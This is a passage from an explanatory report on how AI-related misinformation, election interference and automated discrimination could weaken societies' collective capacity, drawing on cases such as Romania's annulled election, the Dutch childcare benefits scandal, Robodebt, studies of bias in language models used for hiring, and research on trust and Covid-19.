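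Exaggerating the power of AI could also do damage. If most people come to believe that deepfakes decide elections, a losing candidate can blame deepfakes without showing that they changed any votes. In the San Diego survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned about the effect of deepfakes on the midterms (66% compared with 58%), although Republican sponsors had paid for most of the AI advertisements. Because many voters in both parties are concerned, a losing candidate from either party could use deepfakes as an excuse to reject the result.

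Courts and election officials face a hard choice when interference has occurred. Bernardi and colleagues list transparent investigations and, in extreme cases, rerunning the election as remedies. Letting a tainted result stand may put someone in office whom voters would not otherwise have chosen. Annulling it cancels the votes of people who did nothing wrong, and they may see the annulment itself as theft. Whether voters accept an annulment depends largely on how much evidence officials can show. The Romanian court confirmed the result, then annulled it days later on the basis of intelligence reports that the public could only partly check. Georgescu and his opponent in the cancelled run-off, Elena Lasconi, both condemned the decision.

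Romania held the election again in May 2025, after the authorities barred Georgescu from standing. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat the nationalist George Simion by about 54% to 46%. Simion conceded on election night, then asked the Constitutional Court to annul this election as well, alleging foreign interference. The court unanimously rejected his request.

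## Discrimination and injustice as a loss of collective capacity

Even a government whose election everyone accepts depends on people to report crimes, answer official letters and come forward when they are ill. People whom officials have treated unjustly have less reason to do so. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) lists discrimination among the risks that AI poses to democracies, because it could exclude whole communities from public services, voting and representation. Official inquiries have established that automated systems can wrong hundreds of thousands of people. It is much less certain that such wrongs weaken a whole society, and most research on that question is not about AI.

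### Four kinds of unfairness

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. The software has unequal error rates if it is wrong about one group more often than another, for example if it flags a larger share of honest immigrants than of honest people born in the country. Unequal outcomes are differences in what happens to each group, such as how many of its members lose their benefits. These differences can occur without any errors and are not always unjust, but they may be the only sign of a problem that outsiders can see.

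A procedure is unfair if people can't find out why an agency suspects them, or have to prove their innocence with documents nobody told them to keep. People lack redress if they have no realistic way to get a wrong decision reversed. If an agency treats every group equally badly in these ways, it is unjust but not discriminatory.

AI-enabled discrimination and injustice could reduce a society's collective capacity. Wrong decisions waste investigators' time and leave real fraud undetected. People may withdraw from public services, like a mother who avoids a clinic because she thinks it shares her data with the welfare agency. People who find one official procedure unfair may comply less with other rules. Those who can't get an injustice corrected may protest or, in rare cases, become violent.

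### What a 2% error rate means

Suppose 1,000,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them, or 10,000, commit fraud. The software catches 8,000 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the 990,000 honest claimants, or 19,800 people. The agency could truthfully advertise that the software catches 80% of fraudsters and clears 98% of honest claimants, but 71% of the 27,800 people it flags have done nothing wrong, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to one.

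The average of 2% can also hide a large difference between groups. In the table, a minority makes up a fifth of claimants and commits fraud at the same rate as everyone else.

| Group | Honest claimants | Error rate | Wrongly flagged | Share of wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 198,000 | 6% | 11,880 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 792,000 | 1% | 7,920 | 40% |
| All | 990,000 | 2% | 19,800 | 100% |

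The two groups would hear very different things about the agency. A member of the minority who knows 20 other honest claimants from the same group has a 71% chance of knowing at least one whom the agency wrongly suspected. For someone in the majority, the chance is 18%. Both could describe their experience truthfully and still disagree about whether the agency is fair.

Unequal suspicion can also mislead the agency. Suppose the minority makes up a fifth of all claimants, and the agency audits 5% of its files and 1% of everyone else's. Suppose also that 1% of the files in each group involve fraud. Auditors find 100 frauds in the 10,000 minority files they check and 80 in the 8,000 others, so the minority accounts for 56% of the detected fraud. If developers train the next version of the software on these cases without correcting for the unequal audit rates, it will probably flag the minority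 even more often.

Designers can't always solve the problem by making error rates equal. Suppose that 2% of the minority and 0.75% of everyone else committed fraud, and that the software caught 80% of fraudsters and wrongly flagged 2% of honest people in both groups. A flag would then be correct 45% of the time for the minority and 23% of the time for the rest. In 2016 and 2017, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova proved that equal error rates always produce such a gap unless the groups have equal rates of fraud or the software predicts perfectly. Somebody therefore has to make a political decision about whether equal error rates or equally reliable flags matter more.

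### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and later reclaims any overpayment. For years the tax office reclaimed everything when parents made only a small mistake. From 2012 it regarded parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It also treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion.

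From 2013, the tax office used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewers received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that the office's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the office €2.75 million.

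The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. They fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care.

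Counts of children the authorities removed from affected families range from just over 1,600 to 3,104. Neither figure measures how many removals the accusations caused, since some of these families had other serious problems. A 2022 comparison with similar families by Statistics Netherlands found no clear sign that being a victim made removal more likely. It may still have done so in individual cases.

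Correction was slow. The national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of a few hundred parents in 2017, but the highest administrative court kept upholding full repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, and that parents had been powerless to fight back (DutchNews, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and the expected cost of putting things right has grown to several billion euros.

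A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024; roughly, "blind to people and the law"), examined why this had happened. The committee blamed legislators for removing the distinction between mistakes and fraud. Agencies had also justified their anti-fraud work by the money it would recover, which gave them a reason to look for fraud where there was none, and MPs and journalists had demanded toughness. The committee found that the way agencies selected people for checks had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment, and it warned that the underlying patterns were still in place.

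The risk model therefore accounts for only part of the harm. It helped officials choose whom to examine, but officials and judges decided that a family should lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

A separate Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), is easily confused with the tax office's model. It combined personal data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud, and officials used it in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

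The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it stopped the system because the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the judges nor the people affected could check how it worked. The judges also saw a danger that the system would discriminate against poor people or immigrants, but they ruled without finding that it had or waiting for proof of unequal errors. The government did not appeal.

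### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded money from people based on their average earnings. The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview in which the Commission explained the method. A person's benefit depended on what they had earned in each fortnight, but employers reported earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared these totals with the income people had declared and told them to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or confirmed the total, a computer divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their real income.

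Suppose Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, a total of $26,000, and then loses her job. She honestly claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she seems to have received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights. The computer would calculate a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. Someone who earned the same amount every fortnight would not have this problem, so the method was worst for people with irregular work.

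Before Robodebt, a difference between the two sets of figures only prompted an officer to look at a file, and officers checked about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. People had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were five years old, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

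Officials had known about the problem since 2014, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). A departmental analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging, and the commission found that one official had tried to mislead ministers. When the ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials at first withheld the lawyers' warning.

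Members of an appeals tribunal ruled several times against averaging. The department corrected the individual cases but did not appeal, and it kept using averaging. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not allowed, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The government recalculated the first recipient's debt in the hope of avoiding a ruling. It settled the second case, and the court declared that averaged income could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019 a minister announced that the government would stop raising debts on this basis alone. This was five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after newspapers had widely reported false debts.

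*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the scheme affected about 433,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000. The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and, by its own figure, wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being affected by the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

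The government had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.772 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The compensation bill has grown since the commission made that calculation. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million on top of the roughly A$112 million that victims received in 2022. About 125,000 claimants have registered (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). People who want an individual assessment will not be paid until at least mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

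### What Robodebt can show about AI

Robodebt is good evidence of what can happen when an agency automates accusations. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* explains that automation shifted the burden of proof to recipients and made it harder for them to reach a case officer. Robodebt used no machine learning, and anyone who knew the rule could have found the fault by hand, so it is not evidence that AI models are biased or that their complexity hides mistakes.

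An agency could make the same mistake with a far more sophisticated model. It might accuse fewer innocent people, but those it did accuse could find it harder to defend themselves. Mia could use a payslip to show that she earned nothing in October, but she could not easily refute a risk score based on hundreds of details about her life.

The scheme used up some of the state's capacity, since the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. But officials were hiding legal advice before the first automated notice went out. Weak institutions partly caused the injustice, so not all of their weakness resulted from it.

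The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules, and that the government consider having a body audit automated decisions for bias and fairness. These safeguards would be useful whether the software used simple division or a neural network.

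### Bias in newer AI models

Researchers often test hiring software by changing only the name on a CV. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did this with three language models. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11%.

Other models have different biases. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five well-known models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented CVs. Women generally scored higher than equally qualified men, while Black men scored lower than white men. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that several models favoured Black and female candidates once the instructions included realistic details about the employer. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the exact figures are out of date. An employer still can't safely assume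 a model is neutral or guess which group it will favour.

Bias can also persist in a model that no longer produces openly racist text. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often in hypothetical murder trials. An audit that changed only names could have missed this bias.

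Having a person make the final decision may not help much. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose job candidates using AI recommendations. They followed severely biased recommendations up to about 90% of the time.

Employers discriminated long before they had AI. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points. AI makes hiring more discriminatory only if it is more biased than the people it replaces, and an employer can at least test a model on thousands of CVs before using it.

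AI could still change how the harm is distributed. Suppose each of three employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, one good applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If they all use the same software and it makes the same mistakes for each employer, one in ten is rejected by all three. The average error rate is the same either way, but with shared software many more capable people can't get a job at any of the three.

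### Whether unfair treatment lowers trust and turnout

Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second Dutch inquiry, said that some victims' trust in the state could not be restored. *Accountability and justice* concludes that Robodebt made many people less willing to deal with government services. These judgements are plausible, but they do not measure how many people withdrew. Dutch trust in national politics fell sharply in 2021 and 2022, but the country was also going through the pandemic and an exceptionally long attempt to form a government, so it is unclear how much of the fall the scandal caused. Such a fall may also be partly justified if the institutions did not deserve the trust they had before.

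Turnout is no easier to interpret. Voting is compulsory in Australia. In many countries, people who claim benefits vote less than average for reasons such as poverty and poor health, so a simple comparison would show lower turnout among people an agency had accused even if the accusation had no effect.

Ariel White (2019) got around this problem with court records from Harris County, Texas, where cases are randomly assigned to courtrooms, some harsher than others. Among people charged with a minor offence for the first time, a short jail sentence reduced turnout at the next election by several percentage points. Turnout fell substantially among Black defendants but not among white ones. But Alan Gerber and colleagues (2017) studied people who had been to prison in Pennsylvania and found that most of the apparent effect on voting disappeared once they accounted for differences that existed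 before imprisonment. Jail is also far harsher than a wrong letter about benefits, and the defendants White studied had not necessarily been treated unjustly.

There is some causal evidence that people withdraw from services after an injustice. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker (2018) studied what happened after 1972, when the public learned that US government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis for decades. Older Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee, and so probably identified more with the victims, became less likely to see a doctor and more likely to die early. This injustice to a few hundred men seems to have affected the behaviour of a much larger group.

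Such results can be fragile, as one study of policing shows. Matthew Desmond and colleagues (2016) estimated that Milwaukee residents made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls in the year after newspapers reported that police had beaten an unarmed Black man. Michael Zoorob (2020) argued that the result depended on one unusual week at the end of the data, 47 weeks after the report. Desmond and colleagues disputed this.

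Many surveys also find that people who consider the police and courts fair are more likely to say they obey the law. But this may be because law-abiding people have better experiences with the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that researchers had not established that fairer treatment causes people to comply more.

### Inequality between groups and civil war

Political scientists used to doubt that grievances explain civil wars. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) found that once income was taken into account, ethnically diverse countries were no more likely to have a civil war, and that poverty and weak government were better predictors. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004) found no clear effect of income inequality. But these researchers mostly compared whole countries, and a measure of inequality between individuals can miss that one ethnic group is much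 poorer than another.

Later research compared groups directly. Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch (2011) found that ethnic groups much richer or poorer than their country's average were more likely to be involved in civil war, as were groups excluded from political power. The link with exclusion could run the other way, because a government may exclude a group it already expects to rebel. Julian Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2016) tried to rule this out using differences in how Britain and France governed their colonies, which affected who held power after independence. They still found that exclusion made conflict more likely.

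These findings are weak evidence about the effects of biased software, because the studies concern groups without any share in government, often in poor countries with weak states. Most such groups never rebel. Unfair benefit decisions might add to an existing grievance, but no study has connected algorithmic discrimination to a civil war. Even a small effect could still matter if it lasted. For example, doubling a country's annual risk of civil war from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise the chance of at least one war over a century from about 10% to 18%.

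### Local harms and the power to correct them

Sceptics can reasonably object that these harms are local. The Dutch and Australian scandals ruined lives without making either country noticeably less able to feed itself, defend itself or respond to an emergency. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that a systemic risk, one that affects a large part of society, can consist of slow erosion as well as sudden failure. Discrimination could therefore weaken a country gradually, but that possibility is not evidence that it has happened. The danger would be more than local if many governments bought the same faulty software, or if a country lost its people's cooperation when a dangerous disease had just appeared there.

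Courts and voters also corrected some of the damage. Judges ended SyRI and helped to end Robodebt, and Australia's new government kept its election promise to hold the royal commission. A society that can expose its own government's wrongdoing and pay compensation has kept an important part of its collective capacity.

But correction came late, relied on institutions that many countries lack, and didn't always work. Dutch administrative judges upheld the unjust repayments for years, and in March 2021, two months after the cabinet resigned over the scandal, the prime minister's party again won the most seats. Voters weigh many issues, so an election is a poor way to correct harm to a small group. In a country where judges obey the government, the victims might never have received anything.

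### Valuing justice for its effects

Some people will object to treating injustice as a risk factor. A wrongly accused parent has a complaint because the state treated her unjustly, whatever the effect on humanity's survival. If that effect were what made injustice wrong, there would be nothing wrong with mistreating a group too small or frightened to cause trouble. Persecuting a minority could even seem justified if it united the majority.

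The objection is correct about why injustice is wrong, but it is compatible with the claim that injustice weakens a society. A doctor can call domestic violence a public health problem without thinking that the burden on hospitals is what makes it wrong. Similarly, someone can believe that discrimination is wrong in itself and also ask whether it makes a catastrophe more likely. If it did not, the case for ending discrimination would be just as strong.

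The two reasons can still lead to different priorities. Suppose an agency can afford to fix only one of two systems. One wrongly accuses 10,000 members of a large group that might respond with a tax strike, and the other wrongly accuses 20,000 isolated people who will not protest. An official who cared only about stability would fix the first system, while most people who care about justice would start with the second.

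## How a weakened society could make a global catastrophe more likely

Misinformation, election interference and discrimination add to catastrophic risk only if they weaken society in ways that make a disaster more likely or harder to contain. The best evidence comes from Covid-19. Infections were less common in countries where people trusted each other and their governments, although nobody has established that trust was the reason. For nuclear war, climate change and unsafe AI, the evidence is mostly individual cases and plausible reasoning.

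### The proposed routes

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of the ways existing AI could worsen known existential risks. Three of the routes pass through a loss of collective capacity:

- Polarisation. Social media companies use AI to show people whatever holds their attention, which is often content that makes them angry. As voters move apart, their representatives become less willing to compromise and find it harder to pass laws on serious dangers.
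- Distrust. Badly informed people are easier to deceive, and successful deception erodes trust in democratic institutions. Fewer people may then follow official advice in an emergency.
- Diverted attention. An AI arms race could take money and attention away from other dangers, much as some writers feared that Covid would distract governments from climate change and nuclear proliferation.

The table shows how they connect these problems, and the rivalry between states behind some of them, to particular dangers.

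| Danger | Proposed route |
|---|---|
| Pandemics | People who distrust the authorities ignore quarantine rules or refuse vaccines |
| Nuclear war | Competition over AI between nuclear states turns into a military confrontation |
| Climate change | The public and politicians can't agree on the danger or the remedy |
| Unsafe AI | Competing developers cut corners on safety |

Other arrows in the diagram bypass collective capacity. Training AI models produces greenhouse gases, and a terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen. Both would add to the danger even in a well-run society, so they don't support the claim that weakened societies are at greater risk.

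The arrows in the diagram are hypotheses from a position paper, and they have no probabilities attached. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that tension between states affects five of the six dangers they consider, which might make it especially important. But they call such conclusions "speculative at best", because one strong connection could matter more than five weak ones.

### Trust and Covid-19

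Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated how many infections each would have had if all shared the same seasonal risk, altitude, income, population density and likely earlier exposure to related viruses. They then tested whether 28 measures of health care, government and society could explain the remaining differences.

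Infections were less common where people trusted their government, where they trusted one another and where there was less corruption. The researchers estimated how many infections might have been avoided if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which ranked around the top quarter. If trust caused these differences, Danish levels of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%), and Danish levels of trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%).

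Neither official measures of pandemic preparedness nor measures of health care capacity predicted infections. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored poorly on these measures but had low infection rates after the adjustments. The researchers suggest that the measures fail to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. For example, a president can ignore laboratory results even in a country with excellent laboratories.

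However, the study found no statistically significant link between infections and government effectiveness, state fragility, populism or democracy. This is a problem for the wider argument, because government effectiveness and state fragility seem closer to collective capacity than trust does. These factors may still have some effect, and the study could have missed it because the researchers used a strict significance threshold to account for testing so many measures. But the results support a claim about trust and corruption much better than a claim about weak societies in general. Trust also had no clear link with the share of infected people who died.

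The researchers warn that they did not design the study to identify causes. They tested each measure separately, and countries where people distrusted one another also tended to have more corruption and income inequality. The apparent effect of trust may therefore have another cause. Some of the trust surveys also date from 2020 or 2021, when a government's handling of the pandemic could already have changed people's answers.

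*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* measured social trust using surveys from 2002 to 2018 and found lower Covid mortality where average trust had been higher. Because the surveys came before the pandemic, the pandemic can't have caused the differences in trust, but places with more trust may have differed in other ways that protected people.

Researchers also had to estimate infections from incomplete records. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries whose people trusted health workers had more complete data, possibly because those people were more willing to get tested. Bollyky and colleagues would have underestimated the benefit of trust if they corrected too little for missing cases in low-trust countries, and overestimated it if they corrected too much.

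Even if trust does prevent infections, AI would have to reduce trust substantially to matter much. Raising trust in every country to Denmark's level would be an enormous change. If AI lowered trust in government by a tenth of that amount, and the effect were roughly proportional, infections would rise by only about 1%. A similar loss of trust between ordinary people would raise them by about 4%, but nobody has shown that AI makes people trust each other less. The evidence on AI mostly concerns trust in politicians, the media and recordings.

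### Vaccine misinformation

Experiments can test more directly whether false information makes people less willing to protect themselves. *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial run in the UK and the United States in September 2020, before either country had approved a vaccine. Some participants saw misinformation that had recently circulated online, and others saw factual information.

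Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, misinformation lowered that intention by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the United States, compared with factual information. The 95% intervals ran from about 4 to 9 points in both countries. Misinformation that sounded scientific was linked to larger declines. The trial did not track whether participants got vaccinated, and someone who moves from "definitely" to "probably" may still do so.

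Other experiments found smaller effects. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which seeing a single piece of true or false information did not significantly change people's willingness to be vaccinated. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small. In one experiment it describes, false information about Covid slightly reduced intentions to vaccinate but had no effect on other intentions.

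A small effect on each reader could still matter if enough people saw the misinformation. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tried to measure both persuasion and exposure. In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, they tested how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. They used the results, along with crowd ratings and machine learning, to predict the effect of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook during the first three months of the US vaccine rollout. They then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

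Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did the most harm per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The most viewed link, a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged posts together. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people probably saw only the headline.

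According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, flagged misinformation reduced vaccination intentions by a total of 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, and unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced them by 2.28 points. In an exploratory calculation, the researchers estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the unflagged content. The estimate depends on short-term changes in people's stated intentions and on a model's predictions for untested headlines.

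These results suggest that AI could produce much more false material without doing much more damage. If flagged posts had received ten times as many views, they would have reduced intentions by about 0.5 points, less than a quarter of the effect of the unflagged content. AI may do more harm by spreading accurate but misleading stories. Facebook already uses machine learning to decide which posts people see, so AI in this broader sense probably helped the Tribune headline reach so many readers.

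### When a small loss of cooperation matters

If vaccination fell by a few percentage points, the effect could be disastrous or almost irrelevant, depending on how close the outbreak is to the point where it stops growing. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune, and that a vaccine gives complete protection. With 70% of people vaccinated, each case leads to 0.9 new cases and the outbreak shrinks, but with 64% vaccinated, each case leads to 1.08 and the outbreak grows.

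An outbreak that starts with 1,000 cases would produce about 350 new cases in the tenth round of infection at the higher vaccination rate, and about 2,160 at the lower one. But a fall from 90% to 84% would make little difference, because the outbreak would quickly die out either way. At either 40% or 34%, it would spread fast.

In Samoa, two children died in 2018 because nurses had mixed their measles vaccine with the wrong substance, according to *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland*. Campaigners on Facebook then discouraged parents from vaccinating, and coverage fell to 31%. A measles outbreak in 2019 caused more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in the country of about 200,000 people.

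Misinformation was only part of the cause. The nurses had made a real mistake, and the government had suspended the vaccination programme for months. Samoa also recovered its ability to respond, and the outbreak ended after a campaign that vaccinated 95% of eligible people, but 83 people died.

People might not cooperate more readily against a disease much deadlier than Covid. In a survey reported in *Psychosocial and Social Security Risks Linked to Vaccine Misinformation in Romania* (2026), people who believed many false claims about vaccines were much less willing to get vaccinated than people who believed few, and this division persisted across hypothetical pandemics of different severity. But distrust may have caused the false beliefs rather than the reverse, and people may not know what they would do in a real deadly pandemic.

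### An invented estimate for pandemics

No study provides all the numbers needed to calculate how much AI adds to the risk of a catastrophic pandemic, but invented ones show what researchers would need to find out. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe pandemic over some period. With a good collective response, it has a 10% chance of becoming a global catastrophe. A poor response raises this to 12%, and AI is responsible for a quarter of the rise. The addition from AI is then:

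0.20 × (0.12 − 0.10) × 0.25 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

Suppose severe pandemics occur in 200 of 1,000 such periods. If societies respond well, 20 of these pandemics become global catastrophes, and if they respond badly, 24 do. AI accounts for one of the four extra catastrophes.

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, but the inputs differ in how far the true value might be from the guess, as the table shows. The ranges are also invented, and each row changes one input and keeps the other two fixed.

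| Input | Original guess | Possible range | AI's addition to the risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe pandemic | 20% | 10% to 40% | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Rise caused by a poor response | 2 points | 0.5 to 10 points | 0.025 to 0.5 |
| AI's share of that rise | 25% | 0% to 50% | 0 to 0.2 |

A poor response matters most because it could raise the chance of a global catastrophe more than the other factors could. The Covid studies can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because they measured infections or deaths, whereas a global catastrophe also depends on whether farms, power stations and hospitals keep working. A 13% increase in infections might make no important difference in one pandemic but might leave too few healthy people to run the water supply in another.

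AI's share of the rise is the least known of the three inputs. Nobody has measured it even for Covid, and the Samoan outbreak shows that a society can lose cooperation without generative AI. The share could be zero if people would have believed and done the same things without AI. AI would add 2 percentage points with all three inputs at the top of their ranges, and nothing with all three at the bottom. This estimate is too uncertain for a government to use in deciding how much to spend on the problem, but it shows which research would help most.

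### Nuclear crises

Researchers can't calculate how misinformation affects the frequency of nuclear war, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen reason that an AI arms race could make a nuclear first strike more likely. Cyber capabilities might add to the danger if they made one state much better at protecting its own secrets or stealing its rival's. Both effects are plausible, but they haven't observed either.

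A few incidents show that false information can reach people with influence over nuclear policy. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and the exchange ended. During fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, some Indian news outlets repeated a deepfake in which a Pakistani military spokesman seemed to admit that his country had lost two aircraft. There is no public evidence that the deepfake influenced either government, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire within days.

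Neither incident led to a catastrophe, perhaps because officials had other information and time to check. A fake that appeared minutes before a leader had to decide whether to retaliate would be more dangerous. Public distrust could increase or reduce the risk. A leader may find it hard to back down in front of an angry and misinformed public, but people who doubt their government's claims may refuse to support a war.

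### Climate policy

Governments have to keep climate policies in place for decades, which is difficult if each election reverses them. In 2022 the US Senate passed the country's largest climate law by 51 votes to 50. In 2025 it passed, by the same margin, a law that cut back many of the clean energy subsidies. Such narrow majorities make policy unstable, and companies are less likely to build wind farms if they expect to lose the subsidies.

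These divisions predate AI, though AI may widen them. American politicians were already dividing over climate change in the 1990s, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that those thought to do the most damage to the climate have often spread misinformation about it. A poll of attitudes today would not separate the effect of AI from that of decades of lobbying.

Disagreement about the facts may not be the main obstacle either. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 89% wanted their government to do more about climate change. They also found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income to help, but people underestimated how many others would. If people hold back because they think they are alone, networks of fake accounts could do harm by making opposition look more common than it is, even without changing anyone's mind about the science.

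### AI governance

A society that can't agree on facts or pass laws may also fail to control dangerous AI, which Ord estimates is the largest existential risk this century. But there is little direct evidence that misinformation or distrust has made AI less safe.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to identify what a government would need in an AI crisis. They imagined scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and rated how useful various capabilities would be in each. In most cases they judged that a government could use a capability in time only if it had prepared beforehand. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, so a gap in any one of those 12 could ruin the response.

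These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and says it does not put much weight on the specific rankings. It also studied what governments would need to be able to do, but not whether polarisation or distrust prevents them from doing it.

Mengesha and colleagues describe one way disagreement could be dangerous. Some AI developers have promised to take extra precautions once their models cross a threshold, such as being able to help with a cyberattack. If people dispute where the threshold is or whether a model has crossed it, perhaps nobody will act. Misinformation could make such disputes worse, but companies that want to keep pace with their rivals already have a reason to interpret the evidence in their own favour.

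### How divided societies cope

People can deal with an emergency without agreeing about everything. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign to eradicate smallpox while they were enemies. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before the last natural case occurred in 1977.

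Governments can also rebuild trust during a crisis. Bollyky and colleagues describe how officials did this during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2013 to 2016. Liberia and Sierra Leone had both been through long civil wars, and people there had little reason to trust the state. In Liberia, officials trained young community leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and identify people who were ill. In Sierra Leone, local teams worked with the World Health Organization to increase acceptance of vaccine trials.

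These successes show that a divided society can cope, but division may still do harm. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and some might have lived if trust had existed from the start. Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with bodily fluids. A disease that spread through the air before people had symptoms would leave much less time to rebuild trust.

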